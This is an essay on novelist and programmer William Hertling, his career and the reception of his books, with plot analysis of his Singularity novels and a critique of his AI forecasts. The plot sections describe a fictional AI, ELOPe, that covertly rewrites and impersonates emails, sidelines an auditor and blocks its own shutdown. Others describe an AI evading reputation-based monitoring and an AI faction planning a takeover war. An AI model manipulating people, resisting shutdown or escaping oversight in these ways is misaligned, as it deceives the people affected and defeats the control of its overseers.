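# William Hertling: Software Developer and Author of the Singularity Novels

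## From Web Developer to Self-Published Novelist

William Hertling is an American software developer and science fiction writer who lives in Portland, Oregon. Between 2011 and 2018 he published six novels for adults. Four of them form the Singularity series, about the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence and how people live with it over the following decades. He worked professionally on networks, web services and social media, and came to AI as a programmer who liked to extrapolate hardware trends.

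Hertling uses two terms throughout his writing on the subject. He uses "strong AI" to mean a general-purpose, self-motivated intelligence that acts independently and is roughly equal to a human's. The singularity is a period of technological change so rapid that nobody can envision society beyond it. Boyden (2009) explained in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* that most versions start with machines smart enough to design even smarter ones.

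### Software career

Most of what is known about Hertling's early years comes from Hertling himself. In *About*, the long biography on his website, he says he grew up in the days of bulletin board systems, the dial-up message services that hobbyists ran from home before the web. His first venture into online life was a chat system, for which he wired seven phone lines into an Apple //e, a home computer of the 1980s.

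In the mid-1990s, Hertling was a graduate student in computer science at the University of Arizona, along with his friend Gene Kim. In a guest post for the investor Brad Feld's blog, he recalled that a big problem they studied there was how to stream video over networks. Connections were too slow, and computers struggled to compress and decompress the video. Dozens of people kept finding small improvements, and each year somebody announced that next year would be the year of video. Hertling grew impatient with this and made a spreadsheet of hardware trends, on which he later based his AI forecasts.

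Hertling next writes in the biography that he "cofounded Tripwire with Gene Kim", a claim that needs checking. Tripwire is a Portland security company whose software detects changes to a computer's files, which can reveal an intruder's tampering. Kim wrote the original program with Eugene Spafford at Purdue University and released it in 1992. In its own history, Tripwire names Kim alone as the founder, in 1997. TWST's *W.wyatt Starnes* (2001), an interview with the chief executive at the time, says that Starnes and Kim formed the company together in spring 1997. Purdue's security research centre introduced Kim as co-founder and chief technology officer, while IT Revolution's *Gene Kim*, an author page at the company he started later, lists him as founder.

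None of these founding stories mentions Hertling. In his guest post for Feld, he calls Kim the "founder of Tripwire" and doesn't claim to be a founder himself. This doesn't prove the biography wrong, since people use "cofounder" loosely for those who joined early, and other accounts give Hertling the title of director of engineering, which would suit a senior early hire. But the claim that he co-founded the company rests on his own word, and the company's chief executive described only two founding partners.

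Hertling then worked at Hewlett-Packard, where by his own account he led social media strategy and developed several web services. According to Indies Unlimited's *Featured Author*, a profile from when he was writing his third novel, he had spent nearly twenty years in the technology industry and held more than a dozen patents in programming and networking. The patent count probably also came from Hertling, because much of the profile matches his own biography almost word for word.

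He also blogged long before he wrote fiction. In *11 Years of Blogging*, Hertling (2014) dated his first blog, which he kept on a wiki, to January 2003. By December 2005 he was posting at liquididea.com, and in 2008 he moved to a site under his own name.

### From a lunchtime argument to a published book

Hertling's first novel, *Avogadro Corp*, came out of an argument over lunch. By Hertling's account, he claimed that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. His friend replied that people would have to program it and were not smart enough to build something as smart as themselves, then challenged him to describe one scenario in which it could happen. Hertling made one up on the spot by extrapolating from known programming techniques. It became the plot of the novel, in which a program that rewrites emails to make them more persuasive starts using that skill to protect itself.

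The friend's objection is serious, and it explains why the AI in the novel arises by accident. Hertling needed a route to strong AI that did not require any character to understand how to build one. The friend had asked only for a route that was imaginable, and a thriller can show that. Hertling addressed the separate question of whether faster computers make strong AI inevitable elsewhere.

After finishing the manuscript, he drafted a campaign for the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The money would pay for a final round of copyediting, a cover, and page layout, and he expected to have digital editions ready 30 to 45 days after the campaign closed. The draft included endorsements from Kim and from Nathan Rutman, a software architect. Hertling never launched the campaign. He published the book without the money and found the forgotten draft in his account three years later.

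The imprint on the title page, Liquididea Press, shares its name with Hertling's old blog. The paperback had 242 pages and cost $10.99. CreateSpace, Amazon's print-on-demand service, manufactured his paperbacks, so he didn't have to pay for a print run or store the boxes. However, it often printed the covers slightly out of position, so a hard edge in the design could miss the fold of the spine. When Hertling later had the whole series redesigned, he asked for a single image wrapping around each book, which hid the misalignment.

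*Avogadro Corp* appeared in December 2011, after what Hertling called "a two year journey". He announced it with a contest. Readers had a week to promote the book, then had to report in a comment what they had done and, if possible, how many clicks or page views it had brought. The most effective promoter would get a Kindle Fire, Amazon's new tablet, and four runners-up would get $25 gift cards. Hertling had won the tablet in a similar contest run by Tim Ferriss, the self-help author. Soon afterwards Jason Glaspey, who was about to review the novel for the Portland technology blog Silicon Florist, asked him to keep the offer open until the review came out. Hertling thought this would be unfair to the people who had already entered, so he gave away a second Kindle Fire instead.

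His choice of reviewers probably mattered more. By his own account, Hertling sent review copies to programmers, chief technology officers, venture capitalists and people at startups rather than to the usual science fiction reviewers. This was sensible for a novel that is set in a thinly disguised Google and has a plot that depends on server allocations. He described what he had learned in *Indie and Small Press Book Marketing*, a short manual published at the end of 2012.

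The release date of the second novel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, is less certain. Hertling put it in March 2012 in a post about his covers written some three years later, but the book's catalogue date is 14 May 2012. Feld had reviewed it by late June, which fits either date. May is more likely, because the catalogue date for *Avogadro Corp* was about three weeks before Hertling announced that book. If his catalogue dates are wrong, they may therefore tend to be early, whereas a March release would mean this one was two months late. However, a catalogue date may not be the actual launch date, so the evidence only places the release in spring 2012.

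### How the editing grew

As a self-published author, Hertling had to decide how much editing to pay for, and at first he bought little. *Avogadro Corp* had a single copyediting pass, and for years he kept finding Amazon reviews that complained about typos and grammar. *A.I. Apocalypse* followed so quickly that there was hardly time to consider a new cover. Mal Warwick, who reviews books on his own site, gave it four out of five and found its ideas provocative, but he thought the style was much weaker and the lack of an editor and proofreader was obvious.

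By *The Last Firewall*, in 2013, Hertling's editing process had four stages: developmental editing, which deals with story and structure, then copyediting, proofreading of the manuscript, and another proofreading after layout. He also produced a second edition of *Avogadro Corp* to bring it up to the standard of the later books.

Hertling described the process most fully while finishing *The Turing Exception*, the fourth in the series. The copyeditor asked a batch of questions, then returned the manuscript two weeks later with about 4,000 changes. Most were commas and spellings that he could accept with a click, but getting through them still took several days of full-time work. Others required new writing. He added several paragraphs to one scene after a note that it needed more of a character's inner thoughts. Where he had described one event in different ways, or given one organisation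 several names, he had to choose one version and use it throughout. He then sent about 300 changes of his own back for checking. After that, a proofreader found 800 more, and two other people prepared the ebook and the print pages, both of which he had to proofread again.

Late comments from test readers could disrupt this process. Near the end of work on *The Last Firewall*, a test reader was confused about what kinds of vehicle existed in its world. Hertling thought the reader was either Feld or the technologist Harper Reed. He fixed the problem with a single sentence in which the heroine notices ground cars, hover cars and flying cars as she crosses a street. This saved him from making changes in several places and paying for another round of proofreading.

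Between the third and fourth novels, Hertling published *The Case of the Wilted Broccoli* (2014), a detective story for readers aged 7 to 12 in which three schoolchildren solve a mystery in the food supply chain. He wanted drones and computers on the cover.

### Reception

Brad Feld, a venture capitalist who co-founded the startup programme Techstars and ran the investment firm Foundry Group, gave the first book its most helpful endorsement. In February 2012 he wrote on his blog that he had mentioned *Avogadro Corp* in a talk to investors the day before. He called it "a tremendous book that a number of friends had recommended", and said it dealt with issues that would affect people by 2015 if not sooner. Hertling was most pleased that Feld had taken the novel as he meant it, as a case that strong AI was near and would matter a great deal. Hertling (2012) reported in *Wow, I went camping for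 five days. In that time* that by June Feld had also reviewed the sequel and declared Hertling and the thriller writer Daniel Suarez "geniuses" at near-term science fiction.

Feld's first post is better evidence than his later praise because when he wrote it, in February 2012, he was a reader who had heard about the book from friends. He later hosted a guest post by Hertling, and Hertling remembered him as a possible test reader of *The Last Firewall*, so he was closer to a colleague by the time he called Hertling "the Asimov of our generation." Kim, whose description "jaw-dropping" appears in the publicity for *Avogadro Corp*, also knew Hertling, as a friend from graduate school.

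*Wired* magazine also reviewed *Avogadro Corp* in September 2012. Hertling's web page for the novel, *Avogadro Corp*, quotes the magazine's phrase "Chilling and compelling", but he chose it for publicity, so it shows little more than that the reviewer found something to like. Howitt (2019) gave a more independent opinion in Palo Alto Networks' *Cyber Canon Book Review*, for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project that selects books for security professionals. Howitt did not recommend the novel for the Canon's Hall of Fame but thought it excellent and accurate on security.

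| Book | Year | Kind | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avogadro Corp* | 2011 | Singularity series, 1 | Foreword gold, science fiction |
| *A.I. Apocalypse* | 2012 | Singularity series, 2 | Prometheus nominee |
| *Indie and Small Press Book Marketing* | 2012 | Manual | – |
| *The Last Firewall* | 2013 | Singularity series, 3 | Independent Publisher bronze |
| *The Case of the Wilted Broccoli* | 2014 | Children's novel | – |
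| *The Turing Exception* | 2015 | Singularity series, 4 | Prometheus nominee |
| *Kill Process* | 2016 | Thriller on data and privacy | Prometheus nominee |
| *Kill Switch* | 2018 | Sequel to *Kill Process* | – |

Foreword Reviews' entry for *Avogadro Corp* confirms that the book won gold in adult science fiction for 2011. Hertling calls the prize "Science Fiction Book of the Year", which may make it sound bigger than it is. Only independently published books are eligible. Librarians and booksellers judged the entries and, according to Foreword Reviews' *2011 BOTYA Winners Announced* (2012), named 209 winners in 54 categories, nearly four per category.

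Members of the Libertarian Futurist Society nominate novels on the theme of liberty for the Prometheus Award, and a committee chooses a few finalists. None of Hertling's books became a finalist. *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (Libertarian Futurist Society, 2013) lists *A.I. Apocalypse* among twelve nominees, five of which became finalists. Hertling (2013) acknowledged this in *prometheus award finalists* and added that several of the books that beat his were among his favourites of the year. Warwick was therefore mistaken in writing that the novel had never been a candidate for a literary award. *Prometheus Award Finalists Chosen for Best Novel* (Libertarian Futurist Society, 2016) lists *The Turing Exception* among fourteen nominees, and a year later the Libertarian Futurist Society (2017) listed *Kill Process* among sixteen.

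Hertling's biography also claims a nomination for *The Last Firewall*, which came out in August 2013. However, the novel is not among the nine nominees in the Libertarian Futurist Society's *2014 Prometheus Award Finalists* (2014), or among the unsuccessful nominees that the Libertarian Futurist Society (2015) named the year after. Someone may have put it forward without it reaching the official list, or Hertling may have misremembered.

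### Programming after 2011

Hertling kept programming full-time after his first novel, although some accounts say he gave it up for fiction at that point. In 2012 he was still working on web and social media for Hewlett-Packard by day, and he was there while writing *The Last Firewall*. In 2014, after finishing a rough draft of *The Turing Exception*, he wrote about adjusting his day-job schedule to get more consecutive days for writing. Early in 2015 he blamed the same job, among other things, for the lack of new posts on his blog.

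That year he also published as an engineer. IT Revolution's *William Hertling*, an author page at Kim's company, credits him with co-writing a guidance paper with three others on adding automated tests to old code. The page lists him as a senior software engineer at Snapsheet but gives no dates for the job.

Little is on public record about his work since 2019. *Kill Switch* appears to be his latest novel. On *Consulting*, an undated page of his website, Hertling offers advice on where technology is heading, in engagements of half a day to three days. He says that his clients over fifteen years have included chief technology officers, venture capitalists, startup founders and the military.

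## How AI Emerges and Is Governed in the Novels

The four Singularity novels are set roughly ten years apart, from the mid-2010s to 2045. The first two are mostly about how a strong AI could emerge without anyone meaning to build one, and the last two are about how people might live with such machines. John Walker, the programmer who co-founded the software company Autodesk, reviewed all four and described their plots at length in *Books by Hertling, William* on his personal website, Fourmilab.

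### ELOPe and the server ultimatum

Avogadro Corp is an internet giant in Portland that makes its money from advertising. David Ryan leads a project there called ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which suggests wording that is more likely to get the writer of an email what they want. ELOPe analyzes text statistically, and because the company runs the mail service, it can tailor its suggestions to each recipient based on how that person has responded to others. In a trial, it works even on members of the project team, who know that the software has reworded what they are reading.

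In Hertling's own synopsis, ELOPe's analysis needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, which David leaves out when he presents it to the company's leaders. An executive then gives him and his chief architect, Mike Williams, two weeks to cut the load or lose the servers. They can't make the program efficient enough, but it is very good at persuading people. Working late a few days before the deadline, David lets it silently alter any company email that mentions ELOPe, with a directive to maximise the project's success.

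At first David gets what he wanted. Other divisions give up 5,000 servers, and experts in high-performance computing arrive to help. Then people who look too closely at the project get locked out of their accounts or sent on pointless errands, and Mike ends up in Wisconsin just when David needs him. The company's offshore data centre barges get major upgrades for no obvious reason. Gene Keyes, an old auditor who distrusts computers and works from printouts because "paper doesn't change", pieces this together. When the three men try to shut ELOPe down, it anticipates and blocks every attempt. Before the last one, Mike notices from the news that ELOPe has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets. They then have to decide whether they should try to stop it at all.

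David never tells ELOPe to survive or gather resources, but both follow from the goal he gives it. If ELOPe scores each possible edit by how much it raises the project's chance of success, edits that make a shutdown less likely score well, because the project would almost certainly fail if the company took ELOPe off the servers. Edits that bring in servers also score well, because more servers allow more analysis and better edits. So do edits that send away an auditor who might report the project. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate steps, because computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. ELOPe doesn't have to be conscious or hostile for this to happen. Walker compared it to Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which was a formidable contestant even though hardly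 anybody would call it conscious.

This part of the plot holds up well, but it depends on an ability to plan that Hertling more or less leaves unexplained. A program that predicts which wording will get a "yes" can't necessarily plan. To get Mike to Wisconsin, ELOPe has to understand that he is a threat, work out that distance would neutralise him, and write a series of messages that produce the result only days later. David's late-night change gives ELOPe a goal and access to the mail, but it doesn't obviously explain the planning.

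The happy ending is also mostly luck. ELOPe's directive doesn't mention human welfare. Peace and stable markets might be good for Avogadro's business, and so for ELOPe, but the same reasoning could have led it to do something terrible if that had served the project better.

### Could rewritten email steer a company?

The plot's biggest assumption is that changing the words in emails can redirect servers and staff, and eventually influence governments. There was little evidence to test this against when the novel came out. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though at first they seem to conflict.

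*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

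These results seem to favour Hertling, but the AI also wrote much more than the debaters, and much faster. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. ELOPe can't easily use this advantage because it works inside ordinary office emails, where people would question a colleague's three-line note that arrived as 300 words of evidence. The restricted AI is the fairer comparison, and it would still give every message about the project the skill of a coached champion debater.

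*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence, which is closer to what ELOPe does. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. The stealth version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

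However, the stealth chatbot could argue only when its user happened to raise the policy, so its small effect may partly reflect how seldom that happened. ELOPe acts on every internal email that mentions the project, and the readers include the people who allocate servers. It also needs much less than a change of political opinion, because a manager with no strong feelings about server allocation only has to approve a request.

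The other big difference is who the message appears to come from. The persuader was a stranger in the first study and a chatbot in the second, whereas ELOPe writes as a colleague or a boss. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. ELOPe avoids competing with trusted people by impersonating them, which is not persuasion in the usual sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An employee who follows a forged instruction from a vice-president may not have been persuaded of anything. Neither study tested impersonation, which is probably ELOPe's greatest advantage.

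ELOPe's altering of emails is also the easiest thing to expose, because two colleagues who talk in a corridor can discover that the email one sent is not the email the other received. ELOPe could hide its changes in quoted replies, since it handles those too, but it has no control over conversations or paper. The plot depends on many people in a row failing to compare what they sent and received. The holiday shutdown, when the building is nearly empty, helps make this believable.

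Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could now use it. That should make the later chapters, where ELOPe influences government policy, less plausible. The early chapters are more plausible because ELOPe gains only a few thousand servers, inside one company whose entire mail system it can edit.

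### A virus that becomes a society

*A.I. Apocalypse* begins ten years later. ELOPe is still a secret, the former head of Avogadro is president of the United States, and Mike runs the separate company that looks after ELOPe. The new AI comes from a virus written by Leon Tsarev, a high school student who is good at biology. Leon's uncle in Russia builds botnets, networks of hijacked computers, for organised criminals who have threatened to kill him because their botnet is shrinking. Leon writes the virus after they threaten him too.

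Leon borrows his design from bacteria, which can pick up genes from one another. His virus, Phage, finds useful algorithms in the machines it infects and copies them into itself. Variants that defend themselves and spread well crowd out the rest. He releases it, goes to sleep, and wakes to find nearly every connected device running only Phage. Phones, door locks and vehicles stop working, and New York starts to burn because the fire engines can't move. Only ELOPe's private network and some well-protected military systems resist it. Copies of the virus then begin to cooperate, somewhat as cells do in a body, and eventually become aware. According to Feld, by the middle of the book they have formed tribes that trade with each other and have a will to live.

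Phage and ELOPe are both dangerous because they protect themselves, but they came to do so differently. ELOPe protects itself because a programmer gave it a goal that implied doing so. Nobody gave Phage a goal, and it protects itself because the versions that didn't do so didn't survive. People now face a population of AIs with its own internal politics, rather than one machine they might switch off or win over, and they argue about whether to destroy it or negotiate. Meanwhile, ELOPe has been working with Mike to suppress the creation of any other AI, so the supposedly friendly AI of the first book now protects its own monopoly.

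The difficulty is time, since life on Earth took well over a billion years to get from single cells to complex animals, and most random changes to a program break it. Hertling's best answer is that Phage can steal from all the world's software and try the combinations on billions of machines. That would speed evolution up a great deal, but it may not be enough to get from a virus to a trading society within a thriller's timescale. Walker, who had almost no criticism of the series, was persuaded. He thought Hertling had grasped better than most writers how fast events would move once an AI was running on billions of machines, and that the technical detail made "even some of the more outlandish scenes appear plausible".

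### Government by reputation

By 2035, when *The Last Firewall* takes place, AIs are part of ordinary life. The most powerful, known as Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than a human, and no human inspector could follow what they are doing. Mike and Leon run the Institute for Applied Ethics, which was set up to solve this problem after the disaster in the second book. The Institute licenses every AI, and the licence limits what the AI may do. AIs also depend on their standing with their peers under a reputation system, which *The Last Firewall is here* (Hertling, 2013) described as covering humans as well as robots.

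The system is attractive because minds as capable as the AI itself do much of the monitoring, and because no one has to list in advance everything an AI must not do. An AI that cheats or hurts others loses their trust and the benefits that came with it, so it has a selfish reason to behave well even if it doesn't particularly care about people.

Feld compared this with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's robots may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the other two. Asimov put the laws inside the robot's brain, and many of his stories are about cases where they conflict or have unexpected consequences. Hertling relies on society for control, so his AIs can break the rules but will suffer for it if others find out. Feld thought both arrangements "break, evolve,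 or are difficult to predict indefinitely". He is right, but they fail in different ways. A robot can go wrong while faithfully following Asimov's laws, whereas one of Hertling's AIs goes wrong when it stops caring what the others think.

Adam, the villain of *The Last Firewall*, escapes the control of reputation by cutting himself off from the global network, so his peers can't see what he is doing. Reputation restrains someone only while others can observe them and they still need others' goodwill. It restrains an AI less as the AI grows more powerful and needs less from others, and an AI that expects to run the world has no use for a good name. The Institute sends a team to investigate, but the team disappears. Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old who can manipulate the network through an implant in her brain, finally stands in Adam's way. Her role makes for a good climax, but it doesn't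 offer a policy that anyone could copy.

The system also has a political weakness, which is a more interesting idea than the villain Adam. Half the population is unemployed, but AI has made the economy rich enough to end poverty and give everyone a guaranteed income that lets them live as they like. In return, the public tolerates machines smarter than people. A new People's Party, led by an ambitious politician who opposes AI, is now campaigning in the streets. Because the Institute's authority depends on that public tolerance, it could lose control of AI through an election even if every licence and reputation score worked perfectly.

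Readers disagreed about how much room the action leaves for ideas. One reviewer on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing enjoyed the battles but called the basic plot "somewhat trite" and warned that anyone wanting a thought-provoking story about humans and AIs living together would probably not find it here. Warwick, in *After the singularity*, found the story promising but, as with *A.I. Apocalypse*, faulted the editing. Catherine is nineteen in some places and twenty in others, and another character's wound moves between his leg and his arm.

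Walker objected to the very aim of controlling AIs. He wrote that keeping intelligent beings subordinate and unable to act on their own priorities is slavery, and he wondered what people would answer when an AI asked, "By what right?" His objection applies more to the licences than to the reputation system. Humans also have to live with what others think of them, and few would call that slavery, but only the AIs need a licence and face a legal limit on how powerful they may be.

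### Miami and XOR

In *The Turing Exception*, people lower that ceiling sharply. A nanotechnology disaster destroys Miami, and Americans treat it as a terrorist attack by AI. Synopses differ on the order of events. In Walker's version, the United States had already banned all but weak, obedient AI after the fight with Adam, China had followed, and the Miami disaster led to stricter rules everywhere. In others, humans and AIs live in peace until the disaster in 2043. Afterward, a worldwide limit holds AIs to Class II, a small fraction of the intelligence that many of them remember having.

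The American ban causes an economic collapse in which many people die, because about 80% of the world economy had run on AI. It also shuts down millions of humans who had uploaded their minds to computers, since the machines that could run them are now illegal. Catherine, who lives on an island off the west coast of Canada, where AI is still legal, smuggles out copies of stranded AIs and uploaded people.

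Some AIs have meanwhile formed a group called XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. They believe the Earth can belong to humans or to AIs but not to both. XOR constantly runs simulations to compare the AIs' chance of surviving if they attack with their chance if they wait. For a long time waiting looks better, but each new restriction makes it look worse, until one day attacking looks better. An AI breaks out in the African desert, where solar power is plentiful, and starts turning the ground into material for computing. The war that follows is short and involves nuclear weapons and swarms of microscopic robots.

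The argument resembles what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which measures one side takes for its own safety frighten the other into attacking. It is a fair warning about restrictions that leave an intelligent opponent with nothing to lose. But restrictions lower both of XOR's numbers, because an AI held to Class II has worse prospects if it waits and is also less able to win a war. Whether limits provoke an attack or prevent one depends on which number falls faster and whether the limits can be enforced. In Hertling's plot they can't be, because one AI in a desert with enough sunlight can grow unchecked. The same policy might have worked with better enforcement.

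Walker, who disclosed that Hertling had sent him an advance copy, read the book as an attack on panicky regulation and plainly enjoyed it as one. He mocked a country where "there is no greater god" than safety and called the book a thoroughly satisfying conclusion. Feld, who read a draft, found the politics "a delicious caricature" and said he grew more and more anxious as he read. Neither asked whether the restrictions could have succeeded.

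### From AI to personal data

Early in 2015, while proofreading *The Turing Exception*, Hertling said he had written about 15,000 words of a new novel called *Tomo*, about privacy, social networks and data profiling. He added that it had no AI or robots "yet". This draft was almost certainly the start of *Kill Process* (2016), in which Tomo is the world's largest social network. Feld called the book a departure from AI for Hertling but recommended it.

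The heroine, Angie, is a data analyst at Tomo who survived domestic abuse. She uses her access to the company's data to find violent partners and kill the worst of them. When Tomo starts exploiting its users' fears for profit, she sets out to destroy it by building a rival network that no single company controls. The new network lets people own their data and keep it private. In *Kill Switch* (2018), it has grown so large that it hinders government surveillance, and the US government tries to stop it.

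Much of this goes back to the first novel, *Avogadro Corp*, where ELOPe is dangerous because one company handles everyone's mail, and whoever controls the system can read and change it all. Angie has the same sort of access and uses it to kill people without the help of artificial intelligence. Her solution is to break up the store of data, which nobody in *Avogadro Corp* considers. Readers on LibraryThing praised the later novel's realistic hacking, though one who found the book compelling thought some storylines ran too long. Another considered the technical detail far better than in Daniel Suarez's thrillers but the social commentary just as heavy-handed: "Evil people are evil, good guys are saints."

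## His Forecast of Human-Level AI and the Talks Built on It

Hertling wrote *Avogadro Corp* partly to argue that strong AI was near, a view he had reached with a spreadsheet. He listed the processor speeds, memory, hard drives and modems of the computers he had owned, calculated how fast each had improved, and projected those trends forward. He published the resulting dates for human-level AI in a February 2012 blog post, *avogadro corp science fiction is becoming science fact*.

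### From old computers to future inventions

Hertling explained the method in his guest post for Feld, which he later reposted on his own site. He starts by comparing the speeds of two computers of different ages, for example an Intel Pentium Pro from 1996, which ran at 541 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and an Intel Core i7 from 2011, which ran at 177,730. That is a 329-fold increase in 15 years, or about 47% a year. He then multiplies the latest speed by 1.47 for each year ahead, estimates how much computing an invention needs, and finds the year in which ordinary machines will provide it.

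For streaming video, he assumed a picture of 320 by 200 pixels, with one byte per pixel and 16 frames a second. That comes to about 8.2 million bits a second, or about 1.6 million when compressed to a fifth of its size. His trend for home internet connections reached that speed in 2005, the year YouTube appeared.

Hertling preferred computers he owned to the supercomputers in research labs because he thought an invention took off once many people had the hardware to work on it.

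### The 2012 forecast

To predict when strong AI would arrive in this way, Hertling needed to know how much computing a human brain does. He took his two lower estimates from *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The lowest, 10^14 instructions per second, is scaled up from the part of the brain that processes images, because engineers know roughly how much computing the same job takes in software. The second allows 10^4 instructions for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, or 10^15 in total, which Hertling raised to 10^16 to put it midway between the other two. The highest, 10^18, was his own worst case, a brute-force simulation of every neuron, with 10^4 connections per neuron and up to 10^3 firings a second.

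| Computers available | Easy (10^14) | Medium (10^16) | Difficult (10^18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | now | 2016 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |

Each move one cell to the right or down requires each computer to be 100 times faster, which takes 12 years at 47% growth a year (1.47^12 ≈ 102). The starting point is also right, since the 2011 Core i7 was about 560 times too slow to run the easy simulation alone, and 47% growth closes that gap in a little over 16 years.

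Because growth compounds, large disagreements about the brain change the dates little. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, but it moves the date only 24 years later. Compounding also makes the dates in the table depend heavily on the growth rate.

Other forecasters reasoned similarly. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware*, expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, close to Hertling's date of 2028 for the easy simulation on one computer. Hertling was more cautious about hardware than Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations a second in the early 2030s. On Hertling's trend, a single computer reaches that speed around 2046.

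Hertling was less cautious about what the hardware would bring, writing that by 2052 strong AI would be "an absolute certainty". He also mentioned a fourth estimate, of about 10^19, which allows for the brain's glial cells as well as its neurons. That estimate would push the last date in the table to 2058. A fast enough computer also doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to program it.

### The earlier predictions

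Hertling credits the spreadsheet with two early successes. It predicted a music download service in 1999 or 2000, and Napster opened in June 1999. It also predicted streaming video in 2005, the year YouTube launched. How impressive these predictions are depends on when he made the spreadsheet, and his accounts differ. The February 2012 post says 1998. The guest post begins the story in 1994 and says YouTube arrived "nine years later", which would date the spreadsheet to 1996, but its calculation of connection speeds uses a modem he had in 1998.

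The later date is more likely, at least for the version of the spreadsheet he describes. Hertling says that his modems of 1986 and 1998 together predict a connection of 25 megabits a second in 2012, when he actually had 30. He doesn't give the modems' speeds, but 300 and 56,000 bits a second, both plausible for a home user, reproduce his prediction almost exactly. With those speeds, the connection would reach the 1.6 megabits a second needed for video in late 2005. So if he made the forecast in 1998, he was looking seven years ahead for video, which is still good, but only a year or two ahead for music, when people were already swapping MP3 files online.

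Both accounts date from 2012, and neither includes the spreadsheet as it stood in the 1990s. Without it, readers cannot know whether Hertling also made predictions then that failed and that he has since forgotten. The only witness he mentions is Kim, who laughed at the video forecast.

His hard drive prediction is easier to check because he published it before the date arrived. Around 2006, he plotted the capacities of magnetic and flash drives, projected that flash would overtake in 2016, and concluded that the last magnetic drive would be made that year. He was right about capacity, as Samsung began shipping a flash drive of about 15 terabytes in 2016, when the largest magnetic drives held 10. But manufacturers never stopped making magnetic drives, and data centres still buy them in large numbers because they cost less per terabyte. Hertling had extrapolated the trend correctly but chosen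 the wrong threshold, since buyers cared about price. The same could happen with AI, where it's much harder to know which threshold matters.

### Had processors stopped getting faster?

People had been telling Hertling since the mid-1980s that chips were about to reach a physical limit. He usually replied that engineers always found a way round it. When they could no longer raise clock speeds easily, for example, they put more processing cores on each chip.

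Then a group of writers showed him a chart suggesting that growth had slowed, and he checked it against a list of processors on Wikipedia. Hertling found that MIPS had grown by 53% a year from 2003 to 2008 but by only 9% a year from 2008 to 2013. When he swapped in a faster Intel Xeon processor that was missing from the end of the list, growth from 2008 to 2012 came to 31%. He also added up the power of his own devices, which were a laptop and a Treo smartphone in 2008 and a newer laptop, a much faster phone and an iPad Mini in 2013. Their combined power had grown by 51% a year.

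Hertling concluded only that there might or might not be a slight slowdown, and said he wasn't giving up on the singularity. But his forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. The next table applies each growth rate to the 2011 Core i7 and rounds up to the next whole year, as he appears to have done.

| Growth per year | What it measures | Years for 100-fold growth | Easy simulation, one computer | Difficult simulation, one computer |
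|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Listed processors, 2008–2013 | 53 | 2085 | 2192 |
| 31% | With the Xeon, 2008–2012 | 17 | 2035 | 2069 |
| 47% | Hertling's long-term trend | 12 | 2028 | 2052 |
| 51% | His own devices, 2008–2013 | 11 | 2027 | 2049 |

The 9% figure is probably too pessimistic, since it covers only five years and depends on which chip happens to come last on the list. But the 51% figure has a worse problem, because using it in the 2012 forecast counts extra devices twice. It treats a laptop, a phone and a tablet as one computer, so part of the growth comes from adding the tablet, and the forecast already counts the number of computers separately.

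Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, later helped the forecast more than any of these measures. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers released in 2025, does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is rough because those operations aren't equivalent to the instructions Hertling counted, but it suggests that one home computer could reach his easy estimate about three years earlier than he forecast.

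### Does enough hardware produce intelligence?

Hertling argued that hardware only makes an invention possible, so he never expected a home computer with that card to become a strong AI by itself. He also argued that once the hardware is cheap, so many people can try that someone is bound to succeed. The first claim is hard to dispute, but his dates depend on the second, which is less certain.

Daniel H. Wilson, a novelist with a background in robotics, challenged Hertling's forecast when they appeared together in 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012), Wilson said that IBM's Watson came from many separate research efforts, each solving a particular problem, rather than one breakthrough, so progress would come step by step and leave time to react. Hertling agreed that the problems were difficult but replied that the world was full of talented people. Watson ran on $3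 million of hardware with 2,880 processor cores. Hertling expected personal computers to match it by about 2025, when hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts could work on an open-source equivalent.

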